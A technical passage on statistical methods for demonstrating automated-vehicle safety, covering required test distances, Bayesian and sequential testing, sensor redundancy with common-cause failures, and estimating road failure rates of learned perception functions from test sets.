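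Hours driven with an earlier software version still have some value if the new version resembles it, but someone has to argue that it does. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small software changes can alter the system's behaviour considerably. Developers commonly replay recorded sensor data through each new version, which can spare them a new road test for every software change during development, but a new or repositioned camera requires new driving.

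### From aircraft software to test miles

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA published a paper on this problem in software whose failure could kill many people, and Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini published another. The usual target for a catastrophic failure in an airliner was 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the zero-failure rule, showing this at 95 per cent confidence takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on a single aircraft. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) summarise this early work as concluding that some systems need a reliability too high to establish feasibly by failure-free testing alone.

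In *Driving to safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND did similar calculations for cars. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher, an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years. Reported injuries were more frequent, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the same calculation requires only 3.9 million miles without an injury, which the same cars could drive in just over two months.

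These figures apply only if no failures occur. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if some deaths do occur, showing that a fleet is 20 per cent safer than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles. Estimating its death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the hundred cars. They concluded that developers cannot demonstrate safety through test driving alone.

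*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND, the supplier Mobileye and the manufacturer Volvo used a normal distribution for their estimates in the billions of miles, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The inaccuracy matters less for RAND's estimate of 5 billion miles, because a test of that length would include about 43 deaths.

Another objection is that a hundred cars is a very small fleet. A different post under the heading *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* calculates that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. That is right, and a larger fleet would take less time. But these cars would already be on public roads while they gathered the evidence, and few developers would leave their software unchanged for 14 years. A larger fleet does not help a developer who wants the evidence before release. Werling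 and colleagues call it the "Approval Trap" when a company builds its system first and then tries to prove its safety by field testing alone.

### Prior knowledge

The zero-failure rule leaves out everything the developers knew before the test, but Bayesian statistics can include it. The assessor first assigns a probability to each possible failure rate (the prior), then updates these probabilities with the test results.

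With a flat prior, which favours no rate over any other, a test without events must last 20 million hours, the same as under the zero-failure rule. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice that statisticians often describe as uninformative, reduces the requirement from 3.0 / A to 1.92 / A, or 12.8 million hours. The test is about a third shorter only because the Jeffreys prior puts more weight on rates near zero. Betschinske and colleagues do not accept this as a reason for driving less, and recommend a flat prior until there is an agreed method for converting expert knowledge into a prior.

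Strigini, Zhao and their colleagues instead use conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor need only state a part of the prior that they can defend, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the death rate is below our design goal". Infinitely many priors fit such a statement, so the assessor reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives after the test.

Zhao and colleagues apply this to RAND's figures. Let p be the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile, and let the design goal g be a hundred times lower. The assessor is 90 per cent confident that the car meets g, and wants to be 95 per cent confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver. For a test with no deaths, the worst prior places the 90 per cent exactly at g. It places the other 10 per cent just above p, where the car is unacceptable but as hard as possible to expose. After n miles without a death, the confidence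 is

0.9 e^(−gn) / (0.9 e^(−gn) + 0.1 e^(−pn)).

This reaches 95 per cent confidence at 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's 275 million. If the assessor starts with only 10 per cent confidence that the car meets the design goal, it has to drive 476 million miles.

Most of the confidence in the 69-million-mile result comes from the prior. The assessor starts 90 per cent confident that the car is acceptable and needs to reach 95 per cent, so the driving only has to improve the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, a factor of 2.1. An assessor who started at 95 per cent would not need any driving. If the evidence before the test justified only 50 per cent confidence, the same 69 million miles would raise it to only 68 per cent.

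A case built this way needs a justification for the 90 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety subsystem without machine learning could provide it, if engineers can verify the subsystem by conventional means. They would also consider how many similarly verified systems turned out to be free of safety faults. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) offers its reliability estimates for learned components as another source. These suggestions are reasonable, but a developer of a new kind of driving system has few comparable systems to count.

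Conservative inference becomes stricter than RAND's method once people have died. With 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles, rather than RAND's 5 billion, to show that the fleet is 20 per cent safer than human drivers. The records also need enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor whose log records that it failed, but not whether it missed a danger or intervened for no reason. They find that an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can still be dangerously optimistic.

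The same approach gives an answer to the problem of updates. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor believes with some confidence that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculate how far the new version must drive before the assessor can again be 95 per cent confident that it is as safe as a human driver:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
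|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 0 |
| 99 per cent | about 19 million |
| 80 per cent | about 170 million |

One per cent of doubt that the new version is at least as safe as the old one adds 19 million miles to the failure-free distance it must drive. At 80 per cent confidence, the new version has to drive further than the old one did, because the assessor had strong evidence for the old version's design and has only the comparison for the new one. A longer failure-free record for the old version can even weaken the case for the new one. Beyond a certain distance, the worst explanation consistent with the assessor's beliefs is that the old version was nearly perfect and the update made it less safe.

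The method also applies when the software stays the same but the conditions change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven through the winter without a failure and will now drive in summer. They use the fall in the share of adverse scenarios, from 14 to 9 per cent, to support 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous. In their numerical example, 1,000 winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less.

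Salako and Muhammad also describe work by Bishop and colleagues on releasing cars in stages. The developer shows that a small fleet will probably have no failure over a limited period, then uses each period without a failure to justify a larger release, rather than showing a very low failure rate at the outset. This is closer to how companies can collect evidence, but it exposes the public to the risk while there is still little evidence.

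### Stopping early and continuing after an event

Sequential testing, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, lets developers check the result continuously. They compare two possible rates, for example the limit A and a rate ten times lower, and calculate how much better the lower one explains the results so far. With error probabilities of about 5 per cent in both directions, they can accept the car once the lower rate explains the results 19 times as well. With k events, this happens at

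t = (ln 19 + k × ln 10) / (0.9 A).

For the traffic-jam benchmark, that is 21.8 million hours without an event, slightly longer than under the zero-failure rule. But if an event occurs, the developers can continue to 38.9 million hours instead of starting again. A second event in the first 12 million hours would end the test with a rejection.

The software must still stay the same throughout, including after the event, because a team that fixes the fault and continues counting is no longer testing one system. The choice of the two rates also affects the result. Betschinske and colleagues criticise a published proposal that compares a barely acceptable system with a worse one. The proposal's tests are shorter, but they don't guarantee that an unacceptable car will rarely pass.

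### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics for estimating rare extremes from less rare ones. Engineers can use it to estimate the frequency of collisions from near misses, which are much more common. They choose a measure of how close each encounter came to a collision, such as the smallest gap between the car and a pedestrian. Then they fit a curve to the closest encounters and extend it to a gap of zero.

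In a simplified, invented example, a car comes within 2 metres of a pedestrian once in 100 hours, within 1.5 metres once in 1,000 hours and within 1 metre once in 10,000 hours. Each half metre closer makes the event ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, the car touches a pedestrian once in a million hours, and engineers can estimate this from a few tens of thousands of hours of driving. But if each of the last two half metres makes the event only three times rarer, contact occurs once in 90,000 hours, about eleven times as often. The data from above 1 metre can't show which estimate is right.

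According to Betschinske and colleagues, Åsljung and colleagues applied the method to recordings of ordinary driving and obtained collision rates consistent with accident statistics. They used much less driving than the zero-failure rule needs, but the results depended strongly on which measure of closeness they chose and how they fitted the curve.

The extrapolation also assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of near misses, which is a problem for learned driving functions. The assumption is plausible for a car that sometimes brakes a little late. But a car whose detector misses a pedestrian completely doesn't brake at all, and it may not have had increasingly close near misses beforehand.

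The number of times that test drivers take over usually falls as development proceeds. Zhao and colleagues consider extrapolating this trend useful for planning but unsuitable as a basis for safety claims.

### Ten ways of reducing the test distance

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten approaches to shortening field tests, in work funded by the supplier Continental. For each one, they asked whether the reduction in testing can be calculated, what could invalidate the result, what is missing before engineers can use the approach, and whether it works without access to the system's internals. They describe their ratings as subjective.

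| Approach | How it reduces the distance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting hazardous behaviour instead of harm | Hazardous behaviour is more frequent than injury | Analysts may overlook dependencies between the steps that lead to harm |
| Separating the trigger from the response | Engineers can estimate each part separately | Results from earlier vehicles may not apply to the new one |
| Redundancy | Each independent channel has an easier target | Channels may share a weakness, and the analysis needs detailed knowledge of the system |
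| Lower confidence | The formula gives a shorter distance | The claim itself becomes weaker |
| Sequential testing | Developers can continue after an event | The guarantee holds only for suitably strict hypotheses |
| Bayesian statistics | Earlier knowledge replaces some driving | There is no agreed way to set the prior |
| Demanding routes | Hazardous behaviour occurs more often per kilometre | There is no worked-out conversion back to ordinary driving |
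| Extreme value theory | Near misses supplement rare events | There are no criteria for choosing the measure of closeness |
| Replaying old recordings | Old drives become tests of a new system | There is no published, validated method for new sensors |
| Scenario-based testing | Selected situations replace long drives | There is no agreed threshold for sufficient coverage |

Counting hazardous behaviour instead of injuries can greatly shorten the test. In the earlier pedestrian example, one late detection in ten caused severe injury or death. If the same proportion held for all hazardous behaviour in the traffic-jam example, the limit of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour would allow 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ hazardous events per hour, and the test would shrink from 20 million to 2 million hours. But if three in ten hazardous events cause severe injury or death, a car that just meets the new limit causes three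 times as many injuries as the criterion allows.

When engineers estimate the trigger and the response separately, each estimate has its own uncertainty. For an emergency brake, they can estimate how often the system wrongly predicts a collision, and then how often such a prediction makes it brake. Multiplying the two gives the rate of false braking. If engineers have 95 per cent confidence in each estimate, they can be sure of only 90 per cent confidence in the product. To keep 95 per cent overall, they need 97.5 per cent for each.

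Betschinske and colleagues found no major methodological gaps in three of the approaches: counting hazardous behaviour, redundancy and sequential testing. But even these lack guidance and worked examples for practical use. They see particular promise in extreme value theory and in separating triggers from responses, because both also help engineers understand how the system comes close to failing. They found no approach that could fully replace field testing. Scenario-based testing has the widest support among researchers, but developers would probably still need road data to show that their scenarios cover what happens in traffic.

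## Dividing the risk among components and relying on redundancy

The distances in the previous section are so long because the tests count injuries, which are rare and result from a chain of failures. Engineers who know how the car works can measure the rate of each failure separately. Each failure happens far more often than an injury, so measuring its rate takes less data. But the separate rates give the right total risk only if the engineers know how the failures depend on one another.

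### From injuries back to hazardous behaviour

ISO 21448 works backwards from an acceptable rate of harm to an acceptable rate of hazardous behaviour. Betschinske and colleagues write this as

R = A / (P(E | HB) × P(C | E) × P(S | C)).

A is the acceptable rate of harm, and R is the acceptable rate of the hazardous behaviour HB. E, exposure, means that the behaviour occurs where it could hurt someone. C means that nobody can then control the situation, and S means that the outcome is severe enough to count as the harm.

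Suppose a car sometimes brakes hard on the motorway for no reason, and the limit is 10⁻⁸ severe injuries per hour. In 20 per cent of cases another vehicle is following closely. Its driver fails to stop in time in 10 per cent of those, and 5 per cent of the resulting collisions injure someone severely. One false braking in 1,000 therefore causes a severe injury (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001), so the car may brake falsely 10⁻⁵ times per hour, or once in 100,000 hours. By the zero-failure rule, showing this takes 300,000 hours of driving, compared with 300 million to test the injury limit directly.

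Betschinske and colleagues repeat some cautions from Putze and colleagues. If the car can cause the same harm in other ways, the contributions add up, so false braking can account for only part of the limit. The formula also assumes that each step depends only on the one before. An automated car also partly creates the situations it drives in. If it drives slowly and leaves large gaps, impatient drivers may follow it more closely than they would follow a person, and a figure of 20 per cent taken from ordinary traffic would then be too low.

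These probabilities describe traffic and injuries, so engineers can use the formula without knowing how the car works inside. They can save much more testing by dividing the hazardous behaviour itself among sensors and software, but they need detailed knowledge of the design to do so.

### BMW's framework for traffic jams

Werling and colleagues describe how BMW did this for its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. This narrow domain has no crossings and hardly any pedestrians, and a driver is available to take over when prompted. The simplified system in the paper's examples also does not operate in rain.

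The engineers begin by listing hazard scenarios, each pairing a traffic situation with something dangerous the car might do in it. They leave out the possible causes of that behaviour, which keeps the list manageable. Werling and colleagues know of no method that guarantees a complete list. For each short-lived scenario, the engineers calculate how many injuries would result if the car never reacted, and then choose one of three options.

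Developers can accept the risk of a scenario. In the paper's example, a tree falling into the gap between the car and the vehicle ahead would cause about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ severe injuries per hour. This is a small part of the total risk, so the car needs no tree detector. Developers can also change the product, for instance by leaving out automatic lane changes because the sensors could not make them safe enough, or they can require the car to handle the scenario.

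The paper's main example is of the third kind. The vehicle ahead steers around another one that has stopped between two lanes, and the automated car will hit the stopped vehicle unless it brakes. This happens once in 50 hours, and one such collision in ten is fatal. If the engineers allow 10⁻⁹ fatal collisions per hour for this scenario, the car may fail to react with a probability of at most

10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷,

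or once in two million encounters. Nobody can stage that many on a test track, and they are too rare to collect on the road.

The engineers therefore design the car with redundancy. A camera, a radar and a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) each feed a separate neural network trained on its own data. Each sensor and its network form a channel that tracks objects and requests emergency braking if an object comes too close. The car brakes if at least two channels request it. Another part of the software handles ordinary driving, and the vote matters only when that part has not reacted strongly enough.

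Next, the engineers measure how far away each channel detects the stopped vehicle. They record the distance instead of a pass or a fail because a late detection can still reduce the speed of the collision. They also need to know what affects the distance, and changing one factor at a time can miss an effect. In an example with simulated data, a team does this over 100 trials and concludes that the angle of the stopped vehicle makes no difference. The team had varied the angle only at low speed, where it has no effect. When the team tests every combination of factors in 96 trials, it finds that the angle matters a great deal.

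The engineers then combine the data in a Bayesian network, a graph of causes and their effects. BMW's customer cars provide data on how often the scenario occurs and what it looks like. The detection distances come from the test track, and the probability of injury at each collision speed comes from accident research. A computer draws random encounters from this model and calculates the outcome of each.

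In 100,000 simulated encounters with the stopped vehicle, the probability of severe or fatal injury is 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. At one encounter every 50 hours, that is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about seven times the human benchmark for all scenarios combined. Werling and colleagues say a first attempt typically misses its target.

A sensitivity analysis then shows that most of the risk comes from encounters at high speed, in which the sensors detect the obstacle late and the car needs longer to stop. More precise brake control would hardly reduce this risk. Making the sensors react faster would cause more false braking, and lowering the maximum speed would greatly limit when customers could use the system. In the fleet data, vehicles stop between lanes because the next lane is congested, so the engineers instead limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic beside it. They set this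 limit so that the estimated risk meets the target.

After release, BMW keeps checking whether the model was right. In the paper's example, a team analyses every emergency stop manoeuvre in the fleet around the clock and switches the system off on stretches of road where they cluster. Werling and colleagues report that the Personal Pilot is operating within the expected norms but give no figures.

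The framework is a large improvement on waiting for accidents, because engineers can see which assumption produces which part of the risk and then collect data on that assumption. But its output is only as good as the model. The estimate of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ has a margin of about 20 per cent either way, which covers only the randomness of the simulation and not errors in the model, such as a missing scenario or a missing arrow in the graph.

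### The three-sensor vote

Suppose that the engineers stage 1,000 representative encounters and that the three sensors miss the obstacle 0, 1 and 2 times. Werling and colleagues estimate each miss probability as

(misses + 1) / (encounters + 2),

so that they don't treat a sensor without misses as perfect. The estimates are p₁ = 1/1,002, p₂ = 2/1,002 and p₃ = 3/1,002. (A later example in the paper prints the same three estimates ten times too small.) The vote fails if at least two sensors miss. If their misses are independent, the probability of this is

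p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

Engineers who tested the vote as a whole would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate. Knowing the design therefore reduces the data needed by a factor of about 100. However, the estimate is an expected value, not an upper limit that engineers can state with 95 per cent confidence.

It is also 22 times the 5 × 10⁻⁷ required for the stopped vehicle. Three equally good sensors would meet that requirement with a miss probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴ each. If their misses are independent, the engineers could support this estimate with about 2,450 encounters without a sensor miss, instead of two million.

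The car could also brake whenever any one sensor detects an obstacle. It would then fail to brake only if all three sensors missed the obstacle, which has a probability of 6 × 10⁻⁹ if their misses are independent. But a single false detection would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. Requiring two of the three sensors to agree is a compromise between missed and false detections.

Even with the vote, the developers cannot build each channel to a lower integrity level. ISO 26262 allows this for redundant parts only if each part meets the safety requirement on its own, and these channels don't, because each sometimes misses an obstacle.

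### A common cause

The calculation multiplies the miss probabilities, which is correct only if a miss by one sensor makes a miss by another no more likely. Suppose that in one encounter in 10,000, a single circumstance makes at least two sensors miss. The vote then fails with a probability of about

10⁻⁴ + 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴,

ten times the predicted value. The 1,000 staged encounters would probably not reveal the problem, since they have only about a 10 per cent chance of including such a case. Even if no joint miss occurs in them, the engineers can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that joint misses happen in fewer than 3 encounters in 1,000.

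Ruling out a common cause at a level of 10⁻⁵ with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300,000 encounters without a joint miss. A joint miss is a failure of the vote, so this means testing the whole system, which redundancy was supposed to make unnecessary. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. Even if two networks' errors are completely uncorrelated, proving that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the pair directly.

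Werling and colleagues acknowledge that radar and lidar software both sometimes have difficulty distinguishing stationary objects from the background, and the vehicle in their main example is stationary. Their remedy is to measure each sensor's performance in that scenario instead of over all driving. This gives the right miss rate for each sensor, but the sensors may still miss the vehicle at the same time. The example also leaves out errors in the car's estimate of its own lane and in its measured speed, either of which could cause errors in all three channels at once.

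The detection distances raise a similar problem. For one sensor, the known factors explain about 48 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the distance, and the simulation treats the rest as independent random noise. If part of that noise comes from something that affects all three sensors, such as the obstacle's material, late detections will coincide more often than in the simulation. Werling and colleagues describe a way to model correlated noise, but concede that it is hard to estimate how strongly outright failures depend on one another because they are so rare.

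Engineers need far fewer encounters if they suspect a particular cause of joint misses. Suppose low sun is present in 1 per cent of encounters, and the engineers stage 3,000 encounters in low sun without any two sensors missing the obstacle together. They can then be 95 per cent confident that joint misses happen in fewer than one in 1,000 low-sun encounters, so low sun contributes at most 10⁻⁵ to the overall probability of a joint miss. This test takes a hundredth of the 300,000 encounters, but it doesn't cover other causes, including those that nobody suspects.

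### Why independently built systems fail together

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, concluded that separately written versions of a program did not fail independently on the problem they had chosen. Software engineers had once hoped to get independence by having separate teams write several versions and letting the versions vote. Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 versions written independently from the same specification. According to the engineer Jack Ganssle, they ran a million tests on each, and many versions failed in the same way on the same inputs.

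Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and the two researchers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The result undermines the practice of multiplying the versions' failure rates, which assumes that the versions fail independently. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli add that experiments cannot justify this assumption at the very low failure rates that aircraft need, and that expert judgement is too weak to replace experiments. Extra versions can still be useful, and other researchers have used the experiment's data to argue that they are a cost-effective way to make software more reliable.

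Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that the question has returned because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce. But if the same language model writes all the versions, it is a likely common cause of failure.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 why separate teams are not enough. Some inputs are harder than others, and they tend to be hard for everyone. Let θ be the probability that a newly developed version fails on a given input, and let p be the average of θ over all inputs. Then two versions fail together with the probability

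p² + Var(θ),

where Var(θ) is the variance of θ from one input to another. It is zero only if all inputs are equally hard.

For example, suppose that one encounter in 100 involves a low trailer with a dark, dull back. Two detectors each miss 10 per cent of these trailers and 0.1 per cent of everything else, so each misses about 0.2 per cent of all obstacles. Multiplying the two averages gives 4 × 10⁻⁶. The true probability that both miss is

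0.01 × 0.1² + 0.99 × 0.001² ≈ 10⁻⁴,

which is 25 times as high. The detectors don't influence each other at all in this example. For any given trailer, a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely. They fail together only because both find the same trailers hard.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended the model to versions built by different methods, which may tend to fail on different inputs. Suppose the camera has trouble with the dark trailer, and the radar has the same trouble with a different, equally rare object. The probability that both miss is then about 3 × 10⁻⁶, even lower than independence predicts. This is the best argument for combining a camera, a radar and a lidar instead of using three cameras. But the engineers still have to show that hard cases for one sensor are not also hard for another, and heavy spray or an unusually shaped vehicle may be hard for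 several.

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* examines how strongly the errors of neural networks are correlated. The researchers trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or everyday objects in tiny photographs. When both networks had the same training data, the correlation between their errors was about 0.7, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means they always fail together. Using different network designs hardly changed this. Training the two networks on separate data reduced it to about 0.58 for the letters and 0.65 for the photographs.

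The researchers reduced the correlation further by penalising shared errors during training. A mild penalty raised the pair's accuracy by almost one percentage point. A strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but the average accuracy of the individual networks fell from 91 to 72 per cent.

With a correlation ρ and an equal, small miss probability p, two channels miss together with a probability of about ρp + p². For p = 0.002 the results are:

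| Correlation between misses | Probability that both channels miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.001 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.01 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.58 | 1.2 × 10⁻³ |

In the last row, the second channel reduces the number of misses by less than half. However, these networks made errors on roughly 10 to 35 per cent of their images, and a good car sensor misses far less. The researchers caution that the findings don't apply directly to cameras, lidars and radars. They also gave networks different views of the same three-dimensional digits, as a stand-in for different sensors. This reduced the correlation more, but not enough to achieve the savings in test data that independence would allow. So BMW's separate training data probably help, but they don't justify assuming independence.

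Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, calculated how weak dependence between sensor errors affects a three-sensor vote. Their sensors are identical, take 20 measurements per second and each make one dangerous error in 10 million hours. If the errors are independent, the vote fails at a rate of 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ per hour. With a correlation of 0.00001, the rate is about seven million times higher, at 3 × 10⁻¹² per hour.

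The increase looks alarming mainly because the starting point is so small. The vote is still about 30,000 times as reliable as one sensor. The correlation matters much more to developers who use independence to justify a short test. Berk and colleagues calculated how long they must test each sensor to show that the vote fails less than once in 10 million hours:

| Correlation between sensors | Test time without an error |
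|---|---|
| 0 | 40 hours |
| 0.0001 | 5,900 hours |
| 1 | 19.2 million hours |

In the first row, each sensor may make an error every 20 hours. Forty hours of evidence is not enough to release a car, and Berk and colleagues don't recommend doing so. They say the difficulty is then to demonstrate a low correlation between the sensors' errors, which will probably require more driving.

Developers can get more data on sensor reliability by estimating it from disagreements between sensors instead of labelling every object by hand. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth* (Kryda, Berk and colleagues, 2021) compared such estimates with labelled data and found them to be of the right order of magnitude. *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (Kryda, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) used recordings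 from the robotaxi company Waymo. Its estimates could also get close to the true reliabilities, but they changed with the method's settings. This is a serious weakness, because developers without labelled data would not know which settings to trust. The sensors also do not disagree when they all miss the same object, so comparing them does not reveal the error.

### One network from sensors to steering

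An end-to-end model is a single network that turns sensor data into a planned path or into steering and braking. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann (2017) considered the safety requirements of this design very hard to measure. In *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle*, however, Hawke, E and colleagues (2021) see no inherent safety reason against such models. They work at Wayve, a London company that develops them.

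They argue that dividing a car's software into hand-designed parts creates new failures. If the perception software has to put everything into fixed categories, it may misinterpret a person pushing a bicycle and fail to give the planning software the information it needs. This objection also holds against the redundant design, because three sensors that report in the same categories share any mistake in those categories, and a vote among them cannot correct it.

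Hawke and colleagues base their safety case on three ideas. First, the network is only one part of a larger design that engineers can verify. Second, simpler, interpretable methods can guard against specific failures. Third, a large, constantly changing body of driving data can support the overall argument, as they say it does in medicine. They hope developers can use such data to approve new versions quickly, but call this an open question. This is the same problem with software updates described in the previous section.

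Parts of the earlier method still work for an end-to-end model. Working back from injuries to hazardous behaviour doesn't depend on the car's design, and engineers can still list scenarios, count how often they occur and stage them on a test track. But they can no longer use the whole car's failure rate to derive easier targets for its sensors. According to the 2021 study of redundancy, a system in which one network combines all the sensors can only be tested directly. For the vehicle stopped between two lanes, engineers would again need two million test encounters instead of a few thousand.

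Running several end-to-end models side by side would not easily restore the vote, because they output paths rather than yes-or-no answers such as whether there is an obstacle. If one model steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, both paths may be safe, but their average leads straight into the obstacle. The developers could let the models vote only on whether to brake. They could then count the errors in this simpler output, but they would still need to show that the models don't miss the same obstacles.

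Vision-language-action models extend the end-to-end approach by also taking instructions in ordinary language and explaining what the car is doing. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) build a safety case for one such model, SimLingo, which drives in a simulator with a camera as its sensor. They are concerned that a passenger might give the car an unsafe instruction, such as to reverse when someone is standing behind it or to accelerate at a yellow light, which is a hazard that older designs don't have.

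Yu and colleagues' safety case has two reusable patterns, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for carrying out safe ones. Each pattern divides its claim by what the car is doing, and they list nine such situations, including crossing a junction, overtaking and reversing. The argument is therefore organised by instruction and situation rather than by component failure rates.

Engineers could add rates to an argument of this kind. Suppose passengers give a dangerous instruction once in 1,000 hours, the model obeys one in 100 of them, one in ten of those leads to a collision and one collision in ten causes severe injury. The result is

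10⁻³ × 10⁻² × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ severe injuries per hour,

or two-thirds of the human benchmark in the traffic-jam example, from this hazard alone. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the model obeys no more than one dangerous instruction in 100, the engineers would need about 300 representative ones, all of which it rejects. That is an easy test to run in a simulator. The hard part is knowing what passengers will ask for and how often.

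The two protections in the calculation also have a common cause of failure. The model must detect the person behind the car both to reject the instruction and to stop once the car is reversing, so if it misses the person, both protections fail. The explanation it gives the passenger is not an independent check either, because the same network produces it. A separate sensor with its own software could provide one, such as a radar that blocks reversing when something is behind the car. The engineers would then have two channels again and would need to find out how often both miss the same person.

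## From a test-set result to a failure rate on the road

The calculations in the previous section started from a miss rate for each sensor. Developers measure this rate by running the learned function on recordings that people have labelled and counting how many pedestrians it misses. The result is the miss rate on those recordings. Burton and Herd, in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), distinguish this estimated failure rate from the actual rate in use. A safety case needs the actual rate, which can differ from the estimate for several reasons.

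### A perfect test

Suppose developers test a detector on 40,000 images, each showing one pedestrian, and it misses 200 of the pedestrians. Its miss rate is then 0.5 per cent, and its recall, the share of pedestrians it finds, is 99.5 per cent. The safety requirement in this invented example is a recall of at least 98 per cent.

In a perfect test, every label is correct, and the developers have drawn the images independently and at random from the operational profile. If the true miss rate is p, the number of misses in n images follows a binomial distribution:

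P(k misses) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of n. For an upper limit with 95 per cent confidence, developers look for the value of p at which a test would produce 200 or fewer misses only 5 per cent of the time. That value is 0.56 per cent, so they can claim a recall of at least 99.44 per cent, well above the requirement.

Smaller test sets give much wider limits. For *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, Herd and Burton (2024) trained a network to classify German traffic signs. It recognised 470 of the 480 construction-site signs in the test set, a recall of 97.9 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 95.6 to 99.1. They suggest using the lower bound for safety purposes.

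### How real tests differ from a perfect one

Test images often come from video, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Suppose the 40,000 images are 400 clips of 100 frames, with one pedestrian in each clip, and the 200 misses fill two whole clips. The test is then closer to 400 independent trials with two failures, which gives an upper limit of 1.6 per cent instead of 0.56. The correlation doesn't bias the estimate of 0.5 per cent, but it makes the estimate much less certain than the formula implies. If frames from the same clip end up in both the training set and the test set, the developers have practically trained the detector on its own test, and the measured miss rate will be too low.

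Label errors can bias the estimate in either direction. If someone has labelled a figure on a poster as a pedestrian and the detector correctly ignores it, the test records a miss. If 100 of the 200 recorded misses are such errors, the true miss rate is only 0.25 per cent. If instead the labellers overlooked 400 real pedestrians and the detector missed half of them, there were 400 misses among 40,400 pedestrians, or 0.99 per cent, about twice the measured rate. Overlooking pedestrians is the more dangerous error because it makes the detector look better than it is. Burton and Herd warn that labelling errors can also affect some kinds of input far more than others. Computer-generated images avoid most labelling errors, but they may not resemble real roads closely enough.

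The test data may also contain the wrong mixture of conditions, which would violate assumption A1 about the operational profile. Suppose the detector misses 0.3 per cent of pedestrians by day and 2.3 per cent at night. If a tenth of the pedestrians in the test set appear at night, it misses 0.5 per cent overall. On roads where three-tenths of pedestrians appear at night, the same detector misses 0.9 per cent. Dong and colleagues note that developers normally collect balanced training data so that the model performs well in every category. If they test on similarly balanced data and the rare categories are the hard ones, the estimated failure rate will be too high. It will be too low if the test drivers mostly went out in good weather. Developers can correct for a known mismatch by weighting each category by how often it occurs on the road, provided they have enough images from each. They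 can't do this for kinds of situation missing from their data.

Even a representative test set goes out of date. Suppose that a year after release, 3 per cent of the people near the car ride a new type of scooter, and the detector misses 10 per cent of them. The overall miss rate rises from 0.5 to about 0.8 per cent. Changes like this usually make the old estimate too low, because the developers tuned the detector to the old conditions. Better street lighting would have the opposite effect. Dong and colleagues suggest re-estimating the operational profile from data that the system collects in use. This takes fairly little work because it needs no manual labelling. But it shows only that scooters have become common, so somebody still has to label images of scooter riders to find out how often the detector misses them.

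Finally, a change too small for a person to notice can flip a network's output. This doesn't bias the estimated failure rate if the test images are a random sample of road images, because they will contain noise and blur in the right proportions. But the estimate will be too low if the test images are cleaner than those on the road, for example because the developers discarded blurred ones. This sensitivity also means that one successful detection isn't evidence about every similar image.

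### Putting a number on the doubts

Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, use subjective logic to include doubts about the evidence when they judge whether a learned function meets a safety requirement. Subjective logic splits an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. For a test, these are

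belief = passes / (passes + failures + 2),

disbelief = failures / (passes + failures + 2),

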